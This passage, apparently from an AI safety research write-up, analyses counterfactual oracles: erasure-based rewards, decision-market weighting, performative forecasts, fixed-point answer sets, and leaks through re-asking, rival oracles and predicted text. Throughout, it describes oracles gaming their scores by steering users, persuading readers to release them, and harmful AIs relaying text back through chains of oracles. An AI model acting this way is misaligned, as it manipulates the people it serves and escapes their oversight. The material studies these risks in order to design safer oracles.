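With a thousand equally likely stocks and q = 1/1000, the AI selects the top stock, and the expected harm is at most 1,000 times that of a random pick, the same factor as in Armstrong and Levinstein's example. With q = 1%, the AI draws at random from the top ten, and the factor falls to 100. The quantilizer's bound applies to the choice the AI makes, so nobody has to trust the AI to estimate its own impact. But the bound doesn't limit what the AI does through other channels while it calculates the ranking.

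The bound requires that c is never negative. If half of the base actions do one unit of harm and the other half do one unit of good, the base's average harm is zero, so the formula would give a bound of zero even though the profitable slice could consist entirely of harmful actions. The base also has to contain useful actions often enough. Random typing produces the right forty bits for the comet laser with a probability of about 10⁻¹², so q would have to be that small, and the bound would allow a trillion times the base's harm. Quantilizers and random picks both suit tasks that an ordinary attempt sometimes gets right.

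### Funding a second project

The stock picker's random draw doesn't have to be carried out, because everyone can see how the other 999 stocks did. Armstrong and O'Rourke use this in a reward for an oracle that chooses from a fixed list of L stocks. If its choice turns out to have rank r, counting from the best, the reward is (L − r)/(L − 1), which is 1 for the best stock, 0 for the worst and one half on average for a random pick.

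Unfunded research projects produce no results to rank, so Armstrong and O'Rourke propose funding a randomly chosen project alongside the one the oracle recommends and comparing the two. The judges can decide which is better on entirely subjective grounds, so nobody has to define a successful project in advance.

Subtracting the second project's score makes the reward less noisy, and it doesn't change which answer is best, because the oracle can't influence the draw. Suppose the judges are more generous in some years than in others, which adds a variance of 4 to every score, and each project's own luck adds a variance of 1. The favourite's score alone has a variance of 5. In the difference between the two scores, the generosity cancels, leaving a variance of 2 plus whatever the random project's quality contributes.

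The difference also grows when the random project does badly, so an oracle could prefer a project that takes staff or laboratory time from the others. Judges who know which project the oracle chose may favour it, so they should see the results without that information. This precaution does not remove the test's basic weakness. People read the answer before they reward it, so the oracle's reward depends on what they do, and safety depends on the list containing nothing dangerous.

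sandfort, an entrant in Armstrong's contest for oracle questions, combined the random trial with erasures. The oracle names a project as usual. After an erasure, people fund and score a project drawn at random, without learning which one the oracle named. The machine pays the oracle that score if the two projects are the same, and nothing otherwise. With N projects, the expected reward for naming project a is

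(ε/N) · E[score of a | a funded after an erasure].

The factor ε/N is the same for every project, so the oracle does best by naming the project with the highest expected score. sandfort didn't think this made the oracle any safer than an ordinary one with a short list of answers, but liked that people would hardly ever have to score anything. People could put a series of questions to separate oracles and stop at the first erasure. With 20 oracles and an erasure rate of 1%, they would get all 20 answers 82% of the time.

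The drawback is that the oracle rarely earns a reward. With 100 projects and an erasure rate of 1%, the oracle's answer is erased and the random draw matches it in only one question out of 10,000, on average. The other 99 of every 100 random trials use just as many resources, but the oracle learns nothing from them.

### Forecasting every option

The wasted trials become useful if the oracle forecasts how each project would do instead of naming one. Whichever project people try, its result can serve as the label for that project's forecast. But a new problem arises if people simply fund the project with the best forecast.

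Suppose people can fund either a promising project with a 60% chance of success or a hopeless one with a 1% chance. If the oracle reports both figures honestly, people fund the promising project and the oracle's expected squared error is 0.24. If it instead reports 0% for the promising project and 1% for the hopeless one, people fund the hopeless project and the expected squared error falls to 0.0099. The oracle therefore scores better by steering people towards a predictable failure, and nobody finds out that the 0% was false because the promising project is never funded.

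Robin Hanson's decision markets, proposed in 1999, have the same flaw. Traders forecast the results of each possible action, the decision maker takes the action with the best forecast, and the forecasts for the other actions aren't scored. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, give the example of a manager who must hire one of two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B 80%. A trader who thinks the right figures are 70% and 80% can profit only by correcting the forecast for A, and only if the manager hires A, so the trader claims that B is incompetent to get A hired.

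Their solution is to take every action with some probability. If the decision maker takes action a with probability d(a), the forecast for a earns its ordinary score s(a) divided by d(a). The expected reward is then

Σ d(a) · E[s(a)] / d(a) = Σ E[s(a)].

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster gains nothing by influencing the choice and does best by forecasting every action honestly. Suppose people fund the project with the better forecast 99% of the time and the other project 1% of the time. Honest forecasts then have an expected penalty of 0.24 + 0.0099, or about 0.25, whichever project is ahead. Reporting 0% for the promising project raises the expected penalty to about 0.61.

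Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be marked, students neglect the others, unless the assistant gives the unlikely ones proportionally more weight. Students have no reason to work on a question that nobody marks. Similarly, two forecasters who disagree only about an action that nobody takes will always have the same best report, so no scoring rule can make both honest. Chen and colleagues found some exceptions for a single forecaster, but these cover so few possible forecasts that the researchers expect no practical benefit. The weights must also match the final draw. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) defines them by the probability of each action after the last report, which may differ from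 its probability when an earlier forecaster reported.

### What a one per cent random choice costs

Suppose there are 100 projects, and people fund the one with the best forecast, except that 1% of the time they fund one drawn at random from the whole list.

| Project | Probability of funding | Weight on its score |
|---|---|---|
| The one with the best forecast | 99.01% | 1.01 |
| Any other | 0.01% | 10,000 |

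The penalty is small in nearly every decision but very large in one in a hundred. If the oracle forecasts 50% for every project, each squared error is 0.25 and the expected penalty is 25. The actual penalty is about 0.25 in 99% of decisions and 2,500 in most of the rest, with a standard deviation of about 247. Estimating the oracle's average penalty to within 10% would take about 9,800 decisions.

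With human experts, these weights multiply payments of real money. Chen and colleagues show that the possible loss grows without limit as a decision maker comes closer to always taking the best action. They therefore start with a budget and use it to set the minimum probability of each action. If the largest unweighted payment is 1 and the budget is 10,000, each action needs a probability of at least 1/10,000, which for 100 actions adds up to the 1% in the table. With a budget of 1,000, 10% of decisions would be made at random.

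Rewarding an oracle costs no money, but its trainers may be tempted to cap the rewards because huge ones make training unstable. A cap brings back the original problem. In the example with two projects, the less favoured one has a weight of 100. If the trainers cap weights at 10, honest forecasts have an expected penalty of about 0.24, while dismissing the promising project lowers the expected penalty to about 0.07.

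A designer can avoid the large weights by using erasures. In live episodes, people fund the project with the best forecast. After an erasure, they fund a project drawn uniformly from the list, and the machine scores the forecast for that project. Every project has the same chance of a scored trial, ε/N, so the rewards need no weights and stay at their ordinary size. This doesn't save any random trials, since with an erasure rate of 1%, each of 100 projects still gets a trial in one of every 10,000 decisions on average. But every trial now produces a label, while sandfort's version uses only one trial in a hundred.

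Chen and colleagues assume that experts can affect the outcome only through the choice of action. But an oracle's forecast may also discourage the team that has to carry out the project, and inverse weights alone don't remove the oracle's reason to exploit this. Erasures also cover this case, because they leave the team with no forecast to read.

Either way, someone must occasionally fund a project whose forecasts look hopeless. Chen and colleagues doubt that a commitment to do this is credible, because managers prefer to hire faster developers. If the oracle expects its users to overrule the draw whenever the result looks bad, it again has no reason to be accurate about the options they would reject. An automatic draw with money set aside in advance would make the commitment more believable. Options that could kill someone, such as untested treatments, shouldn't be on the list, because it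 would be wrong to commit to using them if they were drawn.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes a way to avoid the random choice. Forecasters predict an observable proxy for each action's consequences, and people take the action with the best forecast. For the research projects, the oracle could predict the grade that an independent panel will give each proposal next month. The panel grades all 100 proposals whichever one gets the money, so every forecast can be compared with an actual grade. The oracle's advice is then at best as good a guide to success as the panel's grades, and the panel must not see the forecasts.

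Chen and colleagues also consider asking one expert for a recommendation and paying them a share of the profit. The decision maker can always follow the advice, and the expert will recommend the best action as long as the decision maker's preferences meet a mathematical condition that holds for anyone who maximises expected value. This works for a consultant who can only choose what to recommend, but with a capable oracle it brings back the problem the baselines were meant to solve, because the oracle gains from anything that raises the profit, including manipulating the people involved.

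### Matching a random text

A list of 100 projects is short enough to vet. Another entry in Armstrong's contest deals with questions whose answer could be any n-bit text, and there are too many of these texts to inspect in advance. People can recognise a correct answer, but some of the possible texts might persuade them to release the oracle. So after an erasure, people check a randomly generated n-bit text instead of the oracle's answer. The oracle earns one point if the random text is correct and identical to its own answer.

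Suppose a random text has a probability p of persuading its readers to release the oracle, and the oracle then gets the full reward. The oracle's answer doesn't affect the generator's output, so p is the same whatever the oracle says. After an erasure, the expected reward is 2⁻ⁿ + p for a correct answer and p for a wrong or manipulative one, so the oracle does best by answering correctly.

The incentive is sound but extremely weak. A correct answer earns its point with probability ε · 2⁻ⁿ, where ε is the erasure rate and n is the number of bits. For a 1% erasure rate and 20 bits, that is 0.01 / 1,048,576, so an oracle that is always right can expect about one reward per 105 million questions.

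| Length of the answer | Questions per expected reward at ε = 1% | Time at 1,000 questions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 102,400 | 102 days |
| 20 bits | 105 million | 287 years |
| 40 bits | 110 trillion | 300 million years |

Twenty bits is less than three ordinary characters of text. An oracle that already understood and pursued its reward might not need to receive any, but a system that has to learn from rewards would learn nothing without them.

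The people who check the answers also face a risk, because in 105 million questions they read about a million random texts. That is roughly the number of different 20-bit texts, so any particular dangerous text of that length has a 63% chance of turning up. The entrant pointed out that some wrong texts may also convince the checkers that they are right, and an oracle that doesn't know the correct answer would name one of those. People would then read it in a live episode, after the oracle had shut down, and it might still do harm.

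A program that can't be persuaded would solve both problems, and such programs, like proof checkers for mathematics, exist for some questions. But they make the random texts unnecessary, because they can check the oracle's own answer after an erasure. A correct answer then earns its point once in 100 questions.

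## Which world the answer describes

Suppose a counterfactual oracle works as intended. A founder asks it how likely her start-up is to succeed, and it answers 40%. That is the chance of success if nobody reads the answer. But she has just read it, so the 40% describes a situation she is no longer in. How much this matters depends on what she asked.

### Rain, floods and reputations

Many outcomes don't depend on what anyone predicts. If a farmer asks how much rain will fall tomorrow, the expected amount is the same with or without a forecast, so a counterfactual oracle gives the same forecast as an ordinary oracle. Other questions can come close to this case if the forecast covers only a short period. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* cites Covid-19 forecasters who looked only a short time ahead so that new public health measures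 would have little chance to change the numbers.

When people want a warning, such as the self-negating prophecies that Holtman wants in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, they want to know what would happen if nobody read the answer. Suppose a town asks how likely the spring flood is to kill someone. If nobody reads a forecast, the chance is 30%. If residents read a forecast of 10% or more, they evacuate, which cuts the chance to 2%. They ignore lower forecasts, which leaves the chance at 30%, so no published forecast can be correct.

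A counterfactual oracle answers 30%, which is the risk the town faces if it gets no warning. An oracle scored on live answers would do best by printing 10%, the lowest figure that still gets people to leave. Its expected squared error would be 0.026, compared with 0.098 for printing 30%.

The counterfactual oracle's public record will look terrible, because it keeps forecasting a 30% chance of a death and someone dies in only 2% of floods. To judge it fairly, the town has to look only at the erased forecasts. Erasures add risk, because nobody evacuates after one. At an erasure rate of 1%, the chance that someone dies in a flood rises by 0.28 percentage points. The 30% takes into account any precautions residents take on their own when they see no forecast, such as watching the river, so it doesn't measure the danger of doing nothing at all.

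The difficult questions are those whose outcome depends on what readers believe. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* gives the example of two online prediction markets, each about whether a particular person will find a research or romantic partner. A high probability makes the person look desirable, while a low one suggests a hidden flaw. A counterfactual oracle would report the person's chance of finding a partner if nobody saw the figure, but potential partners who do see it may change their minds.

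In the bank example, the oracle forecasts a 5% chance of a run, but the chance after the forecast is 8.5%. Few depositors would mind an error of that size. A designer can measure this gap by comparing what happens after live answers with what happens after erased ones, and can warn readers about topics where it is large.

### Erased, never built or impossible

An oracle trained only on historical data has no examples of its own answers affecting the world, so the data don't determine which world it should predict once people start reading its answers. According to *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, it might learn to predict the real world, including the effects of its answer, or a world without the answer. It might also predict a world in which people consult some oracle that it doesn't recognise as itself. Everitt and colleagues expected such a system to keep ignoring its influence, but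 the post describes this as unclear. Designers who want the oracle to predict a particular counterfactual world have to specify it.

Erasure has the advantage that it can really happen, so an oracle can train on the results. Apart from the lost answers, its main weakness is that people who badly want an answer will ask again in different words, which Armstrong warned against.

The designers could instead ask the oracle what would happen if it had never existed. That removes all its answers at once, but people would still need them, and someone asking an important question is evidence that people want an oracle to answer it. The oracle may therefore predict that people in that world build a replacement, and then have to predict what the replacement says. The replacement faces the same problem, and the chain can end in a self-consistent answer, which the counterfactual was meant to avoid.

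Ruling out oracles altogether stops this, but the answer then describes a very different world. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* suggests that a world without AI could still produce useful research on alignment, but not good policies for delaying advanced AI. It is also hard to say what must be ruled out. Trading programs already make predictions that move markets, and people can create an asset bubble without any machine. No one can train an oracle on this counterfactual either, because a random draw can't produce a world where oracles are impossible.

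The last option fills the gap with a simple predictor that always gives the same probabilities. The oracle forecasts what would happen if people read the simple predictor's answer instead of its own. This gives one definite answer about a world close to the real one. But for a question as sensitive as the bank run, the answer depends heavily on the simple predictor. The formula from the first section puts the chance of a run at 15.8% if the predictor gives 20%, and at 71.8% if it gives 70%. The designers, not the oracle, must therefore choose the predictor.

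A small change to the erasure procedure would make this trainable. On days chosen for scoring, the paper would print the stand-in's figure instead of leaving a gap. Readers must not be able to tell that the figure is the stand-in's, or they will react to it differently than they would to a real forecast. The paper would then knowingly print an uninformed number about a bank, which is harder to defend than printing nothing.

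*Underspecification of Oracle AI* also raises the concern that training may favour counterfactual worlds that are easy to predict. Suppose the oracle's data fit two accounts of a world without oracles, one in which the bank has a 30% chance of a run and another in which it has a 2% chance. Honest forecasts have an expected squared error of 0.21 in the first and 0.02 in the second. If nobody can observe the outcome in a world without oracles, a training process that rewards low predicted error will favour the second account, whether or not it is right. Real erasures prevent this by supplying outcomes against which to check the forecasts.

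An oracle may correctly describe another world and still take this one into account. Someone who is asked whether Superman would beat Harry Potter knows that the fight is fictional, but may still pick the answer that will impress their friends. An oracle that knows people will read its answer could do something similar. It would be safer if it didn't know that its answers have readers, but developers would have to find and remove its knowledge of itself, or censor its training data so thoroughly that it couldn't work out its situation from a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions". Changing what the oracle gets rewarded for, as erasures do, is much easier.

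### Heitzig's objection

Heitzig objects to counterfactual questions, however carefully specified, because they assume that the person asking will never read the answer, when anyone who asks an oracle a question intends to read it. He accepts that answers will influence people, since that is why people consult an oracle, but he worries that the oracle might choose between several possible influences.

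His example is the founder, whose investors will read the answer too. Let g(p) be the chance of success after the oracle announces the single probability p:

g(p) = p − (p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(25p/12 + 25/36).

The start-up has a 40% chance of success if the oracle gives no answer. If the oracle announces 40%, the chance falls to about 31%. Suppose the founder should give up her job only if the chance is at least 35%. If she reads 40% and resigns, the actual chance is too low to justify her decision.

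The 40% is still a correct answer about the world where no one reads it, since it could have been erased, but it is a poor guide to her decision.

A forecast of 10%, 80% or 90% would come true if announced. The 80% forecast is unstable, because announcing 79% would lead to slightly less than 79%, and repeated corrections would lower the forecast to 10%. Heitzig worries about choices like picking one of these three.

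### A set of answers built up from silence

Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, fixed by a rule that leaves it nothing to choose. If the rule required only that the chance of success end up inside the announced set, someone would still have to choose, because the set containing only 10% and the set containing only 90% both pass. The whole range from 0% to 100% also passes, but it gives the founder no information.

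His stricter condition allows for readers who take only part of the answer seriously. Write f(C) for the chance of success after the oracle announces the set C. The reported set must satisfy

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

If readers adopt any subset of the set, the resulting chance is in the set, and every value in the set results from adopting some subset. The empty set counts as a subset, and f(∅) is the chance when the oracle gives no answer.

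To calculate anything, the example needs a reaction to sets as well as to single numbers. Heitzig assumes that the founder responds to the midpoint m of the announced range, but that a wide range unsettles her and pulls the chance back towards 40%. If w is the width of the range, then

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) · g(m) + 0.6w · 0.4.

The rule builds the set as follows:

1. Start with an empty set. Its only part is silence, which leads to 40%, so 40% goes into the set.
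2. The parts are now silence and 40%. They lead to 40% and 31%, so 31% goes in.
3. The set {40%, 31%} has four parts. Silence and 40% lead to the same values as before, 31% alone leads to 23%, and the pair leads to 27%.
4. These four values have sixteen parts. Work out where each one leads, add any new values, and continue in the same way.

Values only enter the set, because a larger set has all the parts of the smaller one. A theorem by Knaster and Tarski guarantees that there is a smallest set satisfying the condition, called the least fixed point. In the example, it contains every value from 10% to about 26%, plus some isolated values up to 40%.

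Such a fractured set is awkward to report, so Heitzig also offers a version that uses only intervals. Under mild conditions, the interval runs from the no-answer baseline to the value that repeated announcements would settle on. The founder's interval is 10% to 40%, since her baseline is 40% and repeated announcements would move the figure to 31%, 23%, 17% and eventually 10%. For the newspaper's bank, the same method would give 5% to 10%, as long as readers react to a range much as they react to the numbers in it.

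The founder's set contains 10% but neither 80% nor 90%, because the process starts from a baseline of 40% and can't rise past the precarious value at 80%. Near that value, a small difference in the baseline changes the answer completely. A baseline of 79% would give an interval of 10% to 79%, and a baseline of 81% would give 81% to 90%. Telling 79% from 80% with reasonable confidence takes about 6,400 observations of identical start-ups, which no founder has.

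Heitzig therefore describes an even-handed variant that starts with the baseline and all self-consistent values, which yields the whole range from 10% to 90%. He leaves open which version is better. The smaller set conveys as little as possible, and someone who starts from the baseline would never reach the higher values anyway. The larger set treats all self-consistent answers alike.

The formulas show what each announcement would do to the founder's chances:

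| What the oracle announces | Chance of success afterwards | Is the answer still correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | – |
| 40% (the counterfactual answer) | 31% | No |
| 10% | 10% | Yes |
| 80% | 80% | Yes, but precariously |
| 90% | 90% | Yes |
| 10% to 40% (interval version) | 22% | Yes |
| 10% to 90% (even-handed version) | 41% | Yes |

Both ranges are correct, but the founder's chance is almost twice as high after the wider one. Under a fixed rule, whoever writes the rule makes this choice instead of the oracle. This is safer because a rule written in advance can't serve an oracle's hidden goals in a particular case. But the answer still isn't neutral for the founder, and the narrower range leaves her worse off than the counterfactual answer would.

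The proposal also doesn't remove the unread world, since it builds every set from the chance of success when the oracle gives no answer. Heitzig suggests treating no answer as a refusal. A refusal could alarm investors, who may suspect that the oracle is holding back bad news. A random erasure gives them no reason to suspect this, so erasures seem a better way to measure the baseline. The remaining values are harder to learn because the rule depends on the reaction to every part of the set, but each outcome follows only the set that the oracle announced. Heitzig lists this as an open question.

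### Picking one self-consistent answer

A range from 10% to 90% is of little use to users who need a single number, such as the price of an insurance policy. If they want an answer that stays true after they read it, something has to select one such answer.

The scoring rule may determine which self-consistent answer the oracle gives without anyone noticing. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a strictly proper rule never gives its best score to a self-consistent answer that lies between others, which excludes the founder's 80%. Under squared error, 10% and 90% tie. But under the rule S_g from the section on scoring, with g(o) = o², a self-consistent forecast p has an expected score of p². This is 0.81 for 90% and 0.01 for 10%, so an oracle limited to self-consistent answers would announce 90%. With g(o) = (1 − o)², the scores are reversed and it would announce 10%. All three rules reward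 the same honest forecast when the forecast can't affect the outcome, as with rain, so a designer who switched between them for convenience could unintentionally change what happens to the company.

Researchers have looked for rules without such side effects. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructed a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in yes-or-no forecasts, in a model with audits. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* instead removes the reward for making the world predictable. If a newspaper prints the same forecast o for n similar banks and a share p̂ of them suffer runs, it can use the penalty

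(p̂ − o)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

On average this equals (f(o) − o)², the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance after publication. The certain bank run, which had the best score in the first section, now has a penalty of 0.003, while 10%, 60% and 90% all have an expected penalty of zero. The forecaster no longer gains by creating certainty, but it has no incentive to avoid 90% either. The method also needs several comparable outcomes for each forecast. These should be independent, but bank runs often aren't.

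In Bengio and colleagues' design, the separate code that makes the choice can compare the odds of a specified harm with and without releasing a forecast. If it withholds the forecast, the bank has a 5% chance of a run. Printing 10% multiplies the odds of a run by about 2, and printing 90% multiplies them by 171, so any sensible limit would block the 90% forecast. Printing the counterfactual answer, 5%, multiplies them by 1.8.

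This works well when everyone agrees on what counts as harm. If the code counted a failed start-up as harm, it would announce 90% to the founder, and her chance of success would rise from 40% to 90%. She would welcome this, but her competitors might not. This method chooses answers by their effects, which Heitzig wants to avoid, but people can at least read the criterion and dispute it.

Sometimes no answer is self-consistent. Bengio and colleagues then allow the code to publish the forecast closest to being correct. In the flood example, that forecast is 10%, and the chance of a death after it is published is 2%. The town would never learn that the danger was 30%. A counterfactual oracle handles this case better, because there is always a definite answer for the world in which nobody reads it.

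An advantage of self-consistent answers is that readers can act on them as they stand. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using an oracle that gives such an answer only when exactly one exists and it is desirable. Exactly one exists if any change in the forecast changes the outcome by a smaller amount, as with the 26 companies. Outside such cases, anyone who keeps records can see when a counterfactual answer has misled people, because the live outcomes differ from the forecasts. Records don't reveal when an oracle has picked the wrong self-consistent answer, because its forecasts come true. If a system's motives are in doubt, the error that records reveal seems much safer.

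### Asking about each possible response

People can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the question. If a high forecast of Covid-19 cases always leads policymakers to impose social distancing and a low one never does, no single forecast can be right. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proposes a solution in which the oracle can say that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it. Both statements remain true whatever the policymakers decide after reading them. Climate scientists likewise forecast temperatures for several air pollution scenarios.

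This works only if the question names every response through which the forecast affects the outcome. The founder could ask for her chance of success if investors put in two million dollars, and if they put in nothing. If the answer changed only the funding, both forecasts would stay accurate after publication. But a confident answer may also make her staff work harder, so she would have to specify their effort too. Three yes-or-no conditions require eight forecasts, and only one of them can be checked against an outcome. An oracle scored on that one can gain by misreporting the others, as with the research projects that nobody funds.

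Erasures can cover the routes that the question leaves out. The oracle would forecast the result of each level of funding on the condition that nobody reads the forecasts. Even without a forecast, investors tend to back companies that seem promising, which would make money look more useful than it is. Someone would therefore have to set the funding level at random after an erasure. The founder would then get figures that account for the investors' decision, and the only remaining error would come from the forecast's effect on her and her staff.

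## How influence gets through anyway

A counterfactual answer describes a world in which nobody read it, so when an answer is erased, people have to go without one. This fails most easily when somebody asks the question again.

### Asking again after an erasure

Suppose a random draw erases Monday's forecast about the bank. The editor still wants a figure, so she asks a second copy of the oracle, and the newspaper prints its answer. The machine then scores the first copy on a week in which people read a forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke call the two erasures E₁ and E₂. The editor wants E[F | E₁, E₂], the expected outcome if nobody reads either answer, but the first oracle scores best by reporting E[F | E₁], which includes the effect of the second oracle's answer.

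Both copies have had the same training, so they give the same forecast o. If the editor asks again after a share r of all erasures, the average outcome after an erasure is

(1 − r) · 0.05 + r · f(o),

where 5% is the chance of a run without a forecast and f is the bank's reaction curve from the first section. (This ignores the small chance of a second erasure.) Training moves o towards this average and settles where the two are equal.

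| Share of erased questions that people ask again | Forecasts on which training can settle |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 50% | 7.0% |
| 90% | 9.2% |
| 99% | 9.9% or 87% |
| All | 10% or 90% |

Occasional lapses do little damage. But above about 97%, a second, much higher answer becomes possible, and the oracle's starting point determines which of the two it reaches.

Rephrasing the question has the same effect, and *Underspecification of Oracle AI* adds that different questions can have related answers. Readers who see a forecast of the bank's bond price can infer a good deal about the risk of a run, even if the forecast of the run itself stays hidden.

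An operator can look for this leak by comparing the outcomes of erased questions that someone asked again with those of erased questions that nobody did. The usual fix is to ban asking again. In one example accompanying *Contest*, Armstrong assumes that the programmers don't put the question to any oracle for a month after an erasure. With a daily forecast and an erasure rate of 1%, the newspaper would then have no forecast on 23% of days.

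A single newsroom can keep to such a rule, but doing so is much harder when many people use the same model. Suppose ten customers ask about the bank in the same week, each with a separate draw. The chance that all ten lose their answers is 10⁻²⁰, so practically every scored answer comes from a week in which other people read the model's forecast, even though nobody asked twice. To prevent this, the provider would have to make one draw for the topic and withhold either all ten answers or none. It would need a filter that recognises "Is my money safe there?" and "Should I move my savings?" as the same question. Withholding all ten answers would also give those customers a reason to try a competitor.

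Another option is to let people repeat a question as often as they like and score the oracle only if every answer is erased. With three attempts and a 1% erasure rate, that happens for one question in a million.

People may also consult the oracle while producing the label. In Evan Hubinger's entry in *Contest*, the oracle predicts how a person would answer a hard question with the oracle's help on subquestions. After an erasure, someone writes that answer with this help. Dai worried that the oracle might shape its subanswers to make the main answer easier to predict. Christiano didn't see why it would if it was optimizing only its score on each separate question. Another reader described an extreme case in which every answer is a text that persuades its reader to return the same text. That text would score perfectly on every question that relies on subanswers.

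Hubinger suggested rewarding the oracle only when all the subanswers are erased too. Dai pointed out that people would then have to work through the whole tree of subquestions by hand. With five subquestions per question and four levels, the tree would contain 780 subquestions.

### Two oracles and one price

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* imagines that OpenAI and DeepMind each use a counterfactual oracle to forecast semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what will happen if nobody reads its own forecast, but in that case people still read the other one. Suppose prices react as company profits did in Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment, so that the result is 70% of the unread value plus 60% of the published forecast. If the unread price is 6, the forecasts p and q follow two lines:

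p ← 4.2 + 0.6q

q ← 4.2 + 0.6p

Starting from q = 6, the first oracle forecasts 7.8, the second 8.88, the first 9.53, and so on, with the forecasts approaching the self-consistent value of 10.5. Neither oracle is trying to influence the price, and both predict their erased outcomes well.

The result is fairly harmless when there is only one self-consistent answer, but the bank example has more than one. If two newspapers' oracles both started at 65%, they would push each other's answers up to 90%, just as repeated retraining would do with a single oracle.

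Two oracles can also settle on different answers. In the flood example, residents evacuate if they read a forecast of 10% or more, and no published forecast can be correct. One oracle might forecast 30% and the other 2%. If the 30% forecast is erased, residents read only the 2% forecast, stay at home and face a 30% risk. If the 2% forecast is erased, they read the 30% forecast, leave and face a 2% risk. Each forecast is therefore correct when it is erased, which is an exception to the claim in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that only self-consistent predictions are stable for such a pair.

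Having each oracle predict as if it didn't exist doesn't help much, because with n oracles the forecast still goes through n rounds. In the price example, the forecast is 6 with one oracle, 7.8 with two, 8.88 with three, and 10.45 with ten.

The firms can detect the problem by comparing outcomes after a double erasure with outcomes after a single one. If separate draws each have a 1% chance of erasing an answer, a double erasure occurs on average once in 10,000 days, or about every 27 years.

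A shared draw makes this practical. Both firms seal their answers, and then an unpredictable public random number decides whether to erase both. Answers are now scored only on days when neither forecast is released, so both oracles learn to answer 6, and both answers are erased on one day in a hundred. But all customers then lose their forecasts on the same day. A firm that secretly looked at its answer that day would be the only one in the market with a forecast, so the temptation to cheat is greatest when cheating does the most damage. The agreement also has to include everyone whose forecasts move the price, and it is hard to see how it could include people who run a downloaded model on their own computers.

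A commenter on *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, another of Armstrong's forum posts, suggests a repair that needs no agreement. Each oracle would predict a world in which its own algorithm outputs "Null" wherever anyone runs it, including inside other oracles' predictions. The commenter compares this to simulating a world where every attempt to compute the millionth digit of pi gives 7, and even maths books list it as 7. But nobody has a formal definition of which computations count as the same algorithm. Nor can a random draw produce a world where the algorithm outputs "Null" everywhere, so developers couldn't check the answers against real outcomes.

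### Text from the erased world

According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best suggestions for counterfactual oracles had them predict what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. Dai, for example, suggested predicting the best posts on a research forum. Unlike a rainfall forecast, such a prediction could contain a harmful AI's writing. After an erasure, the world goes on without the oracle's answer, and a harmful AI might get loose before the posts are due and write some of them. An accurate oracle would predict that AI's text, even with no bad motive of its own, and people would read the text when the answer isn't erased.

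When a reader of *Contest* raised this possibility, Dai suggested predicting a private forum inside a safety research team, which outsiders would find harder to reach. The contributor cousin_it described a worse version. In his own entry, people commit to writing a message to their past selves a week after an erasure, and the oracle predicts the message. If they use such an oracle every day, the message from next week can pass on a message from the week after, and so on, reaching a year ahead in fifty-two links. A harmful AI that would appear at the end of that year could send text back along the chain and cause people to build it much earlier.

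cousin_it concluded that people shouldn't use oracles with long answers at all. Dai found this too categorical. A harmful AI in the erased world would have to pay some cost there to gain power in a world where no erasure happened, and not every AI would make that trade. Depending on the probabilities, an oracle might still be the best option available.

In reply to another contributor, cousin_it then proposed a rule to stop oracles from influencing each other's answers. Whenever an oracle that forecasts N days ahead has an answer erased, people stop using oracles for N days. Whoever writes the predicted text then reads no oracle messages during that time, and so can't pass on their influence. If a harmful AI has a 1% chance of appearing in any given year, a message from one week ahead carries a risk of about 0.02%, instead of the accumulated risk of all the years ahead. If the oracle returns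 the single most probable text, such a small risk will rarely affect it. If it draws a sample, as language models usually do, roughly one message in 5,000 would come from a world with a harmful AI.

With separate draws, the oracles would be paused most of the time. If 100 oracles each answer one question a day at an erasure rate of 1%, they work for less than two days on average before an erasure stops them all for a week, compared to about 100 days with a shared draw.

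cousin_it proposed "erasure insurance" to compensate clients for the pauses. He was replying to a contributor who had suggested that users could gain enough power after an erasure to stop a harmful AI from using the chain. If a week without answers costs a client $700,000 and 1% of answers are erased, a fair premium is $7,000 per question. But a large payout changes the world that the oracle describes, because a client who has just received $700,000 will behave differently. The client could also take the money and quietly ask another oracle.

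The size of the risk also depends on what people ask for. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that a model that predicts text should always assign some probability to an AI having written it, and a higher probability when people request something humans are unlikely to produce. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an AI is writing on the forum. If the request is for an ordinary post, which people and AIs are equally likely to write, the chance of an AI author stays at 1%. If the request is for a complete solution to AI alignment, which a human author has a 0.1% chance of producing and an AI 50%, the chance of an AI author rises to 83%. Modest requests are therefore safer but less useful. Operators can get some warning by first asking the oracle for a number, such as the probability that an AI will write the requested text, and training it on erased answers to that question as well.

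In one entry in *Contest*, the entrant accepts that some predicted messages will be harmful and tries to limit their influence with differential privacy, a method for answering questions about a database without revealing much about any one record. The system draws 100 messages from the oracle's predictions, and nobody reads them. A simple program counts how many have some feature, such as sounding panicked, adds random noise to the count and reports the result. Because of the noise, changing one message changes the probability of any particular result by at most a fixed factor. If that factor is 1.07 and ten messages come from a harmful AI, together they can roughly double the probability of a result, which the entrant describes as one bit of influence.

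The noise removes most of the information along with the danger. At this strength it has a standard deviation of about 20 messages, so operators could tell general panic from calm but not much else. For the stricter factor of 1.01, which the entrant also mentions, the standard deviation is about 140, more than the number of messages. A larger sample doesn't help if a tenth of it is always harmful, because the noise has to grow in proportion. Dai objected that this seemed to rule out many desirable uses, including all of his own entries, and the entrant agreed that anyone trying to read the messages themselves would get only noise.

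The entrant also proposed a trading strategy that would stay profitable even if some of the predicted prices were fake. The firm that assumed the fewest fakes would make the most money, so competition would push firms to weaken the protection.

### The judge that nobody may watch

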